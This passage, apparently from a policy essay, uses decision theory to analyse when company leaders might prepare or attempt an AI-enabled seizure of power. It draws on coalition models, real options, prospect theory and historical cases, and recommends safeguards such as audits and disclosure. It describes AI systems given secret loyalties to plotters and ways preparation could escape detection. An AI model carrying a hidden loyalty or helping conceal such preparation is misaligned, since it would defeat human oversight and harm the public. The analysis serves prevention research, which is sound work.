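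These thresholds are for the chance of receiving the reward, which requires the attempt to succeed and the leader to keep the promise. If the chance of success is 30%, and a cheated accomplice ends up as badly off as after a failure, the accomplice must be at least 83% sure that the leader will keep the promise. With the thousandfold promise, the accomplice must still be at least 67% sure, so a larger reward does little to make up for a lack of trust.

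### Why a ruler might not pay

A leader who promises accomplices a share of the prize faces a commitment problem. Once the leader has won, the accomplices have already done what the leader needed, and they can't go to court to enforce the promise. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, uses a model of rulers and their captains to show what could make such promises believable.

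In his main example, a ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger about once every five years. Both have 30 captains, so each has an even chance of winning. Everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. Fighting costs a captain 5, and he needs a salary of at least 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. Thirty captains therefore cost 75 a year and leave the ruler with 15.

Counting all future years, keeping this bargain is worth 100 to the ruler, while paying no one and keeping the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. If the worst the captains can do is stay home from the next battle, the ruler will cheat them. They can foresee this, so nobody fights for the ruler.

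The solution is what Myerson calls a strong court, a group of supporters that can remove the ruler immediately. The ruler then gains nothing by cheating the captains and 100 by paying them, so they can trust the promise. Accepting this limit lets a leader recruit an army that an absolute ruler can't.

But the court works only while the ruler needs it. Myerson notes that an absolute leader who could replace any captain at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them. Forethought argues that AI could put a successful coup leader in this position, because loyal AI systems could replace everyone who helped, including the leader's closest allies. Lock-in would make refusing to pay more tempting. In the example, if no challenger ever came, refusing to pay would be worth 1,800 to the ruler, compared with 300 for paying the same salaries forever.

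AI could also remove a reason to keep talented allies. Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* that dictators commonly hire political loyalists for jobs that require competence. A ruler with loyal and highly capable AI would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence, and might see an able accomplice who knew how the last ruler fell as a needless risk.

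Still, a promise of money may be fairly believable. A ruler who owned everything would hardly notice the loss of 0.001% of it, so a little gratitude might be enough to make the ruler pay. Sharing power is riskier for the ruler, because an ally who can overrule the ruler can probably also remove them. An accomplice might therefore have good reason to expect the quadrillion dollars but little reason to expect a veto. Without a veto, the accomplice would keep the money only as long as the ruler allowed it.

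### Coalitions that expel their own members

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that when one side's gain is the other's loss, people form coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning. This is his size principle. If ten people are enough to win a prize of 100, each can have 10. With twenty members, each would get only 5, so the first ten have a reason to keep the others out.

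The principle is weaker for rewards that people don't have to divide. *Rebel Motivations and Repression* contrasts the spoils of victory, which rebels must share, with the feeling of having achieved justice or taken part in history, which any number of people can enjoy at once. The principle is also weaker for accomplices whose wants are limited, because they would hardly notice a smaller share of an enormous prize.

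A winning coalition may be small. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Forethought's Tom Davidson says that a minority of an army can carry out a coup if the other soldiers think it has already succeeded and don't want to be on the losing side. He thinks a coup could also succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

After a victory, the winners may need even fewer people, and by Riker's reasoning they would then gain by expelling some of their own members. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies which coalitions can survive this. In the paper's theory, a group with enough power can expel everyone else, but its members will do so only if they don't expect to be expelled next.

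Suppose a founder seizes a country with the help of a security chief, a general and an engineer, and their power is 6, 5, 4 and 3 respectively. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel the rest, and those who remain divide the prize in proportion to their power.

| | Founder | Security chief | General | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All four share the prize** | 33% | 28% | 22% | 17% |
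| **The other three expel the founder** | 0% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| **The security chief expels the other two** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The three accomplices have 12 of the 18 units of power, so they can expel the founder, and all three gain by it. At first, they have reason to stop there. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel the weaker. The weaker one expects this and refuses to help.

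This balance lasts only while their relative power stays the same. If the security chief secretly gains control of more AI systems and goes from 5 units to 8, out of a new total of 15, the chief can expel both of the others. What began as a coalition of four would then be a dictatorship under someone who didn't start it.

The founder would have been safer without the security chief. With only the general and the engineer as partners, the founder would have had 6 of 13 units, so nobody would have had a majority and the coalition would have been stable. A partnership of two is almost never stable, because one partner is nearly always stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two.

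Nobody can measure power this precisely, and people don't always betray their allies when they can. But uncertainty can also make a coalition less safe, since a member who wrongly fears expulsion may strike first.

### Pizarro and Almagro

The Spanish conquest of Peru began in the 1520s, when Francisco Pizarro, Diego de Almagro and the priest Hernando de Luque agreed in Panama to explore and conquer the lands to the south and share the gains equally. Pizarro went to Spain to get royal approval, and the Crown's 1529 grant made him governor and captain-general for life. Almagro got command of a fortress and less than half of Pizarro's salary.

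Almagro was furious, but Pizarro won him back with promises, and by the end of 1533 they had captured Cuzco, the Inca capital. Luque died around this time, which left two partners. The Crown then gave Almagro his own territory south of Pizarro's, but the boundary was unclear and both men claimed Cuzco.

Pizarro and Almagro swore a new oath of friendship in 1535, and Almagro left to explore Chile. He found little gold there, came back and seized Cuzco in 1537, taking Pizarro's brother Hernando prisoner. He later released Hernando as part of a settlement, but Hernando then led an army against him, defeated him in 1538 and had him executed. In 1541, Almagro's supporters took revenge by killing Francisco Pizarro at his home in Lima.

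Both partners had become far richer than they could have expected to be in Panama, but they still quarrelled over which of them would rule Cuzco. They had a king who could judge their claims, though he was an ocean away and his rulings helped cause the quarrel. Conspirators who seized the whole world would have no higher authority to judge theirs.

Some leaders do reward their supporters. Myerson cites the Greek writer Xenophon's account of Cyrus the Great, who built the Persian Empire partly on a reputation for rewarding his captains generously after a victory. Such a reputation is valuable to a leader who will need captains again, but it would be worth much less to a ruler with no enemies left and an army of machines.

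### Secrets and informers

Each accomplice also makes it more likely that someone will expose the plan before the attempt. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that the plan stays secret is 0.95ⁿ for n accomplices, or about 60% with ten and 8% with fifty.

More help presumably makes an attempt more likely to work if nobody exposes it. The figures for this in the third column of the table are invented.

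| Accomplices | Chance the plan stays secret | Chance of success if it does | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 50 | 8% | 60% | 5% |

Ten accomplices is the best of these choices, even though fifty would make the attempt itself twice as likely to work. The calculation overstates the leader's chances because it counts only the people who agree to help. If half of those the leader approaches say no, finding ten accomplices means telling twenty people, and the chance of secrecy falls to 36%. But leaks may not be independent, and ten old friends who trust one another may be much safer than ten strangers.

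An accomplice who is thinking of informing has to compare a fairly safe reward with a risky one. Suppose informing would bring a pardon and the government's thanks, which the accomplice values at 120. A share of the prize would be worth 500, but the attempt has a 30% chance of success and the accomplice is only 50% sure that the leader would then hand over the share. If failure and betrayal by the leader are both worth 0, staying loyal is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 500 = 75, so informing is better.

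That calculation assumes nobody else informs. If nine other accomplices each have a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that none of them does is 63%, and the value of staying loyal falls to 47. The other nine can make the same calculation, so each of them has more reason to inform first if they suspect the others.

With the original odds, the leader would have to offer a share worth more than 800 to keep the accomplice loyal. An accomplice whose utility is capped at 700 would inform on the leader no matter how large the share. The leader would do better to raise the accomplice's trust from 50% to 90%, which would give the original share an expected value of 135.

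Informing has risks too. The authorities might not believe the accomplice, or might already be on the leader's side. Then the leader would learn who had talked. A government could therefore make accomplices much more likely to report plots by promising pardons in advance and letting them report to several independent bodies.

### What could make the promises credible?

Mutinous sailors on British merchant ships in the early 18th century faced similar problems of trust. In *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, Leeson models two sailors who succeed only if both rebel. Each should join only if he is confident enough that the other will.

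Sailors reassured one another by signing a round robin, a document with their names arranged in a circle. The signatures showed how many people supported the mutiny. The circle hid the order of signing, so the captain couldn't tell who had started it, and nobody could claim to have signed last and only under pressure. One captain who discovered such a plot still picked a likely ringleader and beat him.

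A round robin would help a modern conspiracy less than it helped the sailors. It hides the ringleader, but if the AI obeyed only one person, everyone would know who was behind the coup. Prosecutors would also want a signed list of conspirators, so any signer could trade it for a pardon. The sailors' main reward was freedom from a cruel captain, which they didn't have to divide, whereas conspirators with a prize to share need protection from one another after they win.

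The conspirators could all take control at the same moment. Each accomplice would take over some of the chips or military machines while the leader took over the rest, so the accomplices wouldn't have to trust a promise to reward them later. They would still face the problem in the table of expulsions, because they would have to stop any of them from gaining a majority of the power later.

Shared keys might keep the balance more stable. The AI systems could be set up to accept important orders only if two of three keyholders approved them. But two keyholders could still work together to exclude the third. Requiring all three to approve would prevent this, but any one of them could then block every decision, and the death of one could leave nobody in control.

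The conspirators could also train the AI itself to answer to all of them and refuse any order to remove a member. As with any agreement that AI enforces, they would first have to make sure the AI had no secret loyalty. A company could ask outside experts to check, but the conspirators couldn't without revealing the plot. If ten accomplices each brought in one trusted expert, twenty people would know about the plan, and the chance of keeping it secret would again be 36%.

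Sharing power also makes the prize less attractive to the leader. Suppose not trying is worth 100, failure is worth 0 and sole control is worth 300, but ruling with two equals is worth only 180. The chance of success the leader needs to justify trying rises from 33% to 56%. In Myerson's model, groups of equals are weaker because every new member gets an equal share, so existing members prefer to recruit fewer. In his example, they settle on a group of 18, compared with 30 for a single ruler with a strong court.

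Accomplices could fully trust a promise of shared control only if they received their share before the seizure, since a leader who had already won could refuse to give it to them. But an accomplice who already had some control could use it to stop the attempt. Forethought recommends a lawful version of this arrangement, in which AI companies share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access.

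## Is it rational to prepare in secret and decide later?

The threshold formula compares an attempt made today with no attempt at all. A leader can also prepare now and decide later, when the odds may be clearer. Economists call this a real option, meaning the ability, secured in advance, to act later if conditions are favourable. The holder doesn't have to act, so if conditions are unfavourable, they lose only what they put into securing the option.

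### How a firm values waiting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a firm that could build a widget factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, the widgets are worth $1,100 on average in today's money, so building now would bring an average profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money, because the firm avoids owning a factory that makes $50 widgets. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

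A larger swing in the price makes waiting more valuable. If the price were going to move to $200 or to nothing, building now would still bring $300 on average, but waiting would be worth $636. As McDonald and Siegel (1982) explain in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, an investor who waits will stay out whether the news is mildly bad or terrible, so terrible news does no extra harm, but very good news brings more profit than mildly good news. They calculate that it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

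The same is true when the uncertainty is about the chance of seizing power. The ambitious leader from the earlier examples values failure at 0, not trying at 100 and sole control at 300, and so would try only if the chance of success were above 33%. If the leader knows that the chance next year will be 30%, being ready to act is worth nothing. If the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the average is still 30%, but the leader would try at 50%. An attempt would then be worth 150, which is 50 more than not trying, and there is a one-in-two chance of this happening, so being ready is worth 25. If the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 60%, being ready is worth 40.

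Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which sets out the theory in detail, stresses that the information an investor waits for improves but is never complete. The same is true of AI. Few people can say how much power the next generation of systems will give to whoever controls it, and greater uncertainty makes being ready more valuable.

Uncertainty also makes people slower to use their options. Pindyck points to oil companies in the mid-1980s, when prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for the right to drill, but spent less developing their fields. Uncertainty about AI could similarly lead more people to prepare for a seizure and fewer to attempt one soon.

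Even someone who would try today may do better by waiting. If a leader values sole control at 10,000, not trying at 100 and failure at 0, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 1,000. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the odds will later rise to 80%, and they otherwise stay at 10%, waiting is worth 0.1 × 8,000 + 0.9 × 1,000, or 1,700.

### A leader who would refuse today

The leader who values sole control at 300 would reject an attempt with a 10% chance of success, because it is worth only 30, compared with 100 for not trying. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the odds will later rise to 80%, but only someone who has prepared could take advantage of them. An attempt would then be worth 240, which is 140 more than not trying. Otherwise, the leader does nothing and keeps the 100. The option to try later is therefore worth 0.1 × 140, or 14.

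The main price of the option is the risk that someone discovers the preparation. If discovery would cost the leader the full 100, and its probability is d, preparing is better than not preparing when

(1 − d) × 114 > 100

This is true as long as d, the chance of discovery, is below about 12%. A leader who sensibly refuses to attempt a seizure today may therefore still gain by preparing for one. With a 10% chance of discovery, the leader has a 7.2% chance of ending up with sole control and an 11.8% chance of ruin, and preparing still has a slightly higher expected value than not preparing.

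The table shows the highest acceptable chance of discovery for other values, assuming the later attempt would have an 80% chance of success.

| Chance that the odds become favourable | Value of the option | Discovery costs 100 | Discovery costs 50 | Discovery costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 5% | 7 | 6.5% | 12% | 41% |
| 10% | 14 | 12% | 22% | 58% |
| 30% | 42 | 30% | 46% | 81% |

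The odds of success matter too. If the opportunity that has a one-in-ten chance of arising offered 50% odds instead of 80%, the option would be worth only 5, and preparing would make sense only if the chance of discovery were below 5%.

The steps in the right-hand column also have innocent purposes. A chief executive who gains more authority inside the company, or more friends in government, can usually give a good business reason for it and loses little if people notice. Forethought points out that there is no sharp line between some misuse of AI and legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern may become visible only over many separate uses. A leader could therefore acquire much of the option to seize power without ever intending to use it.

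On AXRP, Tom Davidson makes a similar distinction in explaining why he puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He thinks company leaders will quite likely keep adding to their own power in small ways. He is less sure that any of them will do something egregious, such as giving AI a secret loyalty. If a secret loyalty were discovered, the loss would probably be close to 100, unless the loyalty could pass for a training fault.

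### Countries that kept the nuclear option open

Nobody has data on preparations for an AI-enabled seizure of power, but political scientists have studied how countries prepare to build nuclear weapons. At least 29 countries have taken steps toward building them and 10 have succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about a 2022 book by the political scientist Vipin Narang. Narang calls some of these countries hedgers, meaning they prepare so that they can "exercise the option quickly if they decide to". He says Japan and Germany hedge in case the United States stops protecting them.

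Countries that tried to build nuclear weapons in secret have mostly failed. Other countries caught Iraq, Libya and Syria, and South Africa is the only one that finished a bomb while hiding the work from nearly everyone. This record may overstate the risk of discovery, since a country that began in secret and quietly gave up might never appear in it.

If discovery is more likely than not, preparing in secret is a bad bet for anyone who would lose everything. Narang argues that leaders try anyway because they often expect to lose the programme but keep their regime. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until 2024. In the table, a leader who expects to lose only 10 can accept a 58% chance of discovery. But the leaders of Iraq and Libya eventually lost power after American military action, so a leader who expects to keep the regime can be badly wrong.

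A country is harder to punish than a chief executive, who has no army and lives under someone else's laws. But a nuclear programme needs buildings that satellites can see.

Suspected preparation can also alarm rivals into acting first. Iran had much of what it needed for a bomb but had not built one. This readiness provoked its enemies, and *Revisiting Iran’s Nuclear Threshold* (Brewer and Panda, 2026) discusses why it failed to deter Israel before the strikes of 2025. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said he would have supported building the bomb if he could return to his time as defence minister.

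A company leader faces the same danger. In the main example, preparing is worth 108 if there is a 5% chance that the authorities discover it. If there is also a 10% chance that a frightened rival ruins the leader first, preparing is worth only 97, and the leader should not prepare.

### Audits as a tax on the option

Suppose outside audits raise the chance of discovery from 5% to 20%. The expected value of preparing is then 0.8 × 114, or about 91, so the leader does better not to start. Audits can deter preparation in this way even if they are useless against an attempt already under way, which could still have an 80% chance of success.

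International nuclear inspections rest partly on this idea. The rules are meant to deter countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons "by the risk of early detection", according to a passage quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA, the United Nations agency that carries out the inspections, says deterrence matters in very few cases, if any. It puts more weight on reassurance, because distrust between countries can itself be a reason to want nuclear weapons. Audits of AI companies could likewise reassure rivals who might otherwise prepare out of fear.

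Requiring companies to disclose what their AI can do also makes the option less valuable, because its value depends partly on the fact that the leader may learn of a good opportunity before anyone else does. If the government and the company's board learn of it at the same time, they can respond. If their response cuts the chance of success from 80% to 50%, the option's value falls from 14 to 5. Forethought also recommends telling outsiders who is using the AI, for what and with how much computing power, and protecting whistleblowers in case the other measures fail. Whistleblower protection matters most when the leader needs human help, because any accomplice could report the plan.

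Audits have to be accurate as well as strict. If they wrongly ruined 5% of leaders who had prepared nothing, staying honest would be worth 95, and the highest chance of discovery a leader would accept would rise from 12% to 17%. Punishing people for steps that have an innocent purpose would weaken deterrence in this way, because honest leaders take those steps too.

An audit that comes too late can be dangerous. If a leader has finished preparing but has only a 20% chance of success, an attempt might have an expected value of 60, less than waiting is worth. Once an audit is certain to expose the preparation, waiting is worth nothing, and trying at once has the higher expected value. If the leader could instead confess and keep a life worth 80, giving up would be the better choice.

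This is a reason to begin audits before anyone has much to hide. Forethought wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but thinks removal becomes "increasingly costly" once they are well established, clearly justified and easy to maintain. Dismantling a popular safeguard would also give everyone else a reason to scrutinize the leader.

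### Does opportunity create the intention?

The calculation describes someone who thinks about seizing power long before it is possible. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider it only when they see a clear opportunity, in which case safeguards that prevent the opportunity would also prevent the intention. On this view, a leader might first do the calculation when the chance of success was already 80%.

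Such a leader would have the option of seizing power without having deliberately prepared for it, because the company's ordinary growth would have created it. A search for secret plans would find nothing. It would help to limit how much any one person can do with the company's AI, whatever that person currently intends.

Research on military coups gives some reason to doubt that people stop intending to seize power when they lose the opportunity. Many rulers try to protect themselves by creating other armed forces to balance the army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, compared security forces across countries and examined 16 cases in detail. Coups against rulers who did this were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist the coup, but attempts were no less common. Attempts even became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force.

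Soldiers who see a rival force being built may think they must act soon or lose the chance, as the theory of options would predict. They may also resent the new force. Rulers who fear a coup are presumably more likely to create such a force, which could hide some of its deterrent effect.

De Bruin's findings are about people who already have weapons and keep them, so a rival force makes their opportunity worse without taking it away. An AI company's leader starts with no soldiers, so strong safeguards could prevent an opportunity from arising, and Forethought's suggestion may well hold in that case. The findings are more worrying for a leader who already has an opportunity and learns that new rules will soon remove it.

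### When the option is worth little

The option to decide later is worth less if it may expire before the leader can use it. If there is an even chance that rivals will catch up before a good opportunity arrives, the option in the main example is worth 7 instead of 14, and the acceptable chance of discovery falls to 6.5%. McDonald and Siegel find that an investor also acts sooner when the opportunity might suddenly vanish. Suppose the leader has a 50% chance of success today, and next year would have an 80% chance if the company kept its lead but no realistic chance if it didn't. Waiting is better only if the company is more than 36% likely to keep its lead.

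Pindyck's firm can see the price of widgets in the market, but a would-be usurper has to estimate the chance of success and may get it wrong. If half of the opportunities that seemed to have an 80% chance of success really had a 5% chance, an attempt would succeed 42.5% of the time, and the option would be worth less than 3.

A dislike of risk can also reverse the case for preparing. For someone who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the whole plan is worth about 97, less than the 100 from not preparing, even if discovery is impossible. The same person would still make the attempt if the 80% chance arrived, since it would then be worth 192. Someone who foresaw this might not prepare, to avoid the temptation.

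Many people would also refuse to plan for something they think is wrong. Someone who would reject a seizure at any odds gains nothing from having the option. Others might be tempted by good odds but hate the years of deceiving colleagues that preparation could involve. They would bear that moral burden for certain, even though the attempt would probably never happen. In the example, a moral burden of 14 is enough to stop the leader from preparing, while it would take a burden of 140 to stop the leader from acting once the chance of success reached 80%.

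## How do people weigh small chances, and what do leaders who are losing do?

People rarely give each outcome a weight equal to its probability, although the calculations so far mostly assume that they do. The best-known account of how people choose between gambles is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It describes how people choose, not how they should. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters.

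According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now. Losses matter more to them than gains of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. A change also matters less the further it is from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. Winning $200 instead of $100 matters more than winning $1,200 instead of $1,100, and someone who has already lost $1,100 minds losing another $100 less than they minded losing the first $100.

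The remaining part of the theory is probability weighting. People choose as if small chances were larger than they are, and as if moderate and large chances were smaller. This is different from misjudging the odds, because someone who knows that a chance is 1% can still give it too much weight.

In the 1992 version, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, an outcome with probability p gets the weight

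w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, each student chose between gambles and a range of guaranteed amounts, so the researchers could work out how much cash each gamble was worth to that student. The researchers then fitted the formulas to each student's choices and reported the medians.

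The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value, but valued a 95% chance at only $78. The median student also thought a 95% chance of losing $100 was only as bad as losing $84 for certain, and so would rather gamble than accept a certain loss of $90. Of the 25 students, 22 tended to take risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and to avoid them when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

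### Long shots and even chances

Imagine an attempt that brings a gain of G if it succeeds and a loss of L if it fails. With a 1% chance of success, the gain gets a weight of 0.0553. The loss is 99% likely and gets a weight of 0.945. The attempt looks worthwhile when

0.0553 × G^0.88 > 2.25 × 0.945 × L^0.88

This is true if the gain G is more than about 63 times the loss L. Someone maximising expected value would need a gain 99 times the loss. The table gives the same comparison for other chances of success.

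| Chance of success | Weight on the gain | Gain needed by expected value, as a multiple of the loss | Gain needed under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 99 | 63 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 19 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

People with these preferences dislike gambles at even odds but like long shots. They are more willing to gamble than an expected-value maximiser when the chance of success is below about 4%, and less willing when it is higher.

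The effect on a seizure of power therefore depends on how ambitious the person is. The leader from the earlier examples, who values sole control at 300, could gain 200 or lose 100. Treating those numbers as amounts to win or lose raises the threshold from 33% to about 60%. If sole control were worth 10,000, the gain would be 99 times the loss, and the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. A moderately ambitious leader would hold back from some attempts that would raise expected value, while an extremely ambitious one would make some that would lower it. Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², by contrast, people are more cautious about long shots as well.

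These figures are rough. The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could otherwise win about $202, so the 2.7 in the table overstates their reluctance to gamble. The weighting formula fits well only for chances between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The formula gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 1 in 4,600, but many people would treat it as zero.

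### Would people choose this way for a much larger prize?

The general pattern has held up well. In a replication led by Ruggeri (2020), 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 study. The results matched the originals for 94% of the questions, although most of the effects were smaller. The part of the theory that matters most for leaders who are losing is that people who are cautious about gains take risks to avoid losses. This was the least reliable finding, and it held in only 73% of the comparisons across countries.

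Professionals also depart from expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices between hypothetical investments, and 53% chose in a way that broke the independence axiom. They also mention a study in which experienced oil executives showed the usual mixture of caution and risk-taking, also with hypothetical money. But studies like these include hardly anyone who resembles the founder of a leading AI company. Ruggeri's team discarded the answers of six people who said they were billionaires, because it doubted them.

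Larger stakes don't seem to remove the attraction of long shots. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment at Beijing University in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. However, they gave these values as selling prices, which people tend to set high.

Three months' income is still tiny compared with control of a country, and nobody in these experiments risked prison. The 1992 formulas also give absurd results for enormous prizes. With each extra toss in the St Petersburg game, the weight falls by only about a third while the value of the prize rises by 84%, so the formulas again make the game worth an infinite amount. Since people won't pay huge sums to play, the formulas must fail when prizes are large enough, and control of the long-term future may well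 be that large.

### Risks that people learn from experience

People give small chances too much weight mainly when somebody tells them the odds. In Hertwig, Barron and colleagues' *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, half of 100 students read a description of each gamble. The other half learned about it by pressing buttons, as many times as they liked, to see random outcomes. One choice was 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points. The gamble was chosen by 48% of those who read the odds and 20% of those who used the buttons. The typical student using the buttons had pressed the gamble's button only seven times, and 18 of the 25 students in that group never saw the 32.

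In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined the results of many experiments on this gap, covering more than 70,000 choices. On average, learning the odds from experience instead of a description changed people's choices by 9.7 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, and it nearly disappeared when both were risky. The largest cause was that people sampled too little to see every outcome.

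Nobody has experience of AI-enabled seizures of power, so a leader who relied on experience might never take the idea seriously. A leader whose AI adviser put the chance of success at 5% would be relying on a description instead, and might treat that chance as if it were 13%. So even an accurate estimate could make an attempt more tempting. But staying within the law is also a gamble for the head of an AI company, and Wulff and colleagues found little difference between description and experience when both options were risky.

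### A founder who used to be ahead

A founder whose company has lost its lead may keep the old position as the reference point. Suppose the founder once expected a future worth 100, but the lawful future is now worth 20. An attempt to seize power would either win back the 100 or leave the founder with 0, so it has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 20%.

If the founder has accepted the new position, an attempt could gain 80 or lose 20. Loss aversion makes that unattractive, and under the 1992 formulas the threshold is about 37%. If the founder still feels entitled to the 100, not trying means a certain loss of 80. Failure means a loss of 100, which feels only slightly worse, and success means no loss at all. The attempt then looks better when

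w(1 − p) × 100^0.88 < 80^0.88

This is true if the chance of success is above about 7%. Given the same facts and a 10% chance of success, the founder who can't accept second place would make an attempt and the other founder would not.

The calculation depends on people taking more risks when they face losses, the finding that replicated least well. It also requires knowing the founder's reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman say there is no formal theory of how people choose one. A founder may get used to second place within months or still feel cheated years later.

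### Gambling for resurrection

Even a leader who weighs probabilities correctly can have good reason to take a long shot when things are going badly. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace it to citizens' power to remove their leader. Citizens usually know less than their leader about whether a war was a good idea, so they have to judge the leader by the result. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, because making peace would mean losing office.

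Suppose that making peace now is worth −20 to a country at war. Fighting on has a 10% chance of a victory worth 50 and a 90% chance of a defeat worth −60, so it is worth −49 on average and the country should make peace. But if only victory would keep the leader in office, the leader has a 10% chance of staying in office by fighting on and no chance by making peace. As Game Theory 101's *Gambling for Resurrection* explains, a leader who would suffer the same consequences from peace as from defeat has nothing to lose by continuing.

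In the threshold formula, S has fallen close to F. With F at 0 and W at 300, reducing S from 100 to 3 lowers the threshold from 33% to 1%. Other people may suffer terribly if the gamble fails, but their suffering raises the threshold only if the leader cares about them.

Someone who fails to seize power usually suffers much more than someone who loses a job. In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who expect to leave office in a regular way, such as by losing an election, have much to lose from starting a conflict, while those who expect a coup or a revolution have little to lose and much to gain. They test this against more than 80 years of international conflict. A greater risk of losing office doesn't seem to make leaders in general more likely to start a crisis, and may make them less likely.

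Most chief executives who lose their jobs leave through regular procedures. They usually keep a fortune and can start another company. An executive who values dismissal at 60 would still need a 20% chance of success. One who expects to go to prison for fraud anyway might value that future at only 5, and would then need less than a 2% chance.

### Taking a risk to stay in office

Goemans and Fey (2008) show in *Risky but Rational* that leaders may want risk even if everyone has the same information. In their model, a leader stays in office if more than half of a group of supporters stay loyal, and each supporter is more likely to stay loyal if a conflict goes well.

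Suppose a leader has 200 supporters, and the expected result of the conflict gives each a 40% chance of remaining loyal. By Goemans and Fey's formula, the leader has about an 8% chance of staying in office. A riskier strategy might be equally likely to lower every supporter's chance to 30% or raise it to 50%. The average is still 40%, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises to about 25%, because a terrible result is hardly worse for the leader than a bad one. A leader whose supporters each have a 60% chance of remaining loyal has the opposite incentive, since a gamble between 50% and 70% would reduce the leader's chance of staying in office from 92% to 75%.

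Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders doubted they could keep fighting with any prospect of success after 1917. They also feared that a peace without substantial gains would lead to revolution, because they had refused to reward the working class with political reform. They chose the submarine campaign knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States declared war in April, and by November 1918 Germany had lost the war and the Kaiser had abdicated.

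British leaders had less reason to gamble because they expected to win and were willing to share some power at home, where a 1918 law more than doubled the number of people who could vote. They knew about the submarine threat but wouldn't offer terms that might have removed Germany's need to gamble. Goemans and Fey use this single case to show that the mechanism can operate, because the factors it depends on are hard to measure across many wars.

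Traders who are losing sometimes take similar gambles. By the end of 1994, the trader Nick Leeson had hidden losses of about £208 million from his employer, Barings Bank. Admitting them would have ended his career, so he kept betting. Within two months, the losses had reached £827 million and the bank had collapsed. Other people bore most of the additional loss, while his own punishment might have been much the same if he had stopped. But traders who gamble and win may never be caught, so we can't tell from famous disasters how often people take such gambles or how often they work.

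### Strong motives and weak means

Falling behind in a race to build advanced AI lowers the threshold, but it usually also lowers the chance that an attempt to seize power would succeed. The table uses invented numbers, with F at 0 and W at 300.

| Person | Value of not trying (S) | Threshold | Chance of success | Better to try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure chief executive of the company in front | 100 | 33% | 25% | No |
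| Chief executive of a company that has just lost its lead | 60 | 20% | 10% | No |
| Chief executive of a company far behind | 20 | 7% | 1% | No |
| Chief executive facing dismissal from the company in front | 20 | 7% | 25% | Yes |

The company far behind has weaker AI and probably less money and computing power. Other companies and the government may have systems that can detect or defeat its plans. Its leader has a stronger motive than the first two executives in the table but is much less able to act on it.

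Such a leader may therefore take other kinds of risk, such as skipping safety tests, releasing a dangerous model early or spending the company's remaining money on one enormous training run. These gambles are much easier to attempt than a coup, and most of them are legal, but they could still endanger many people even if the leader could never seize power.

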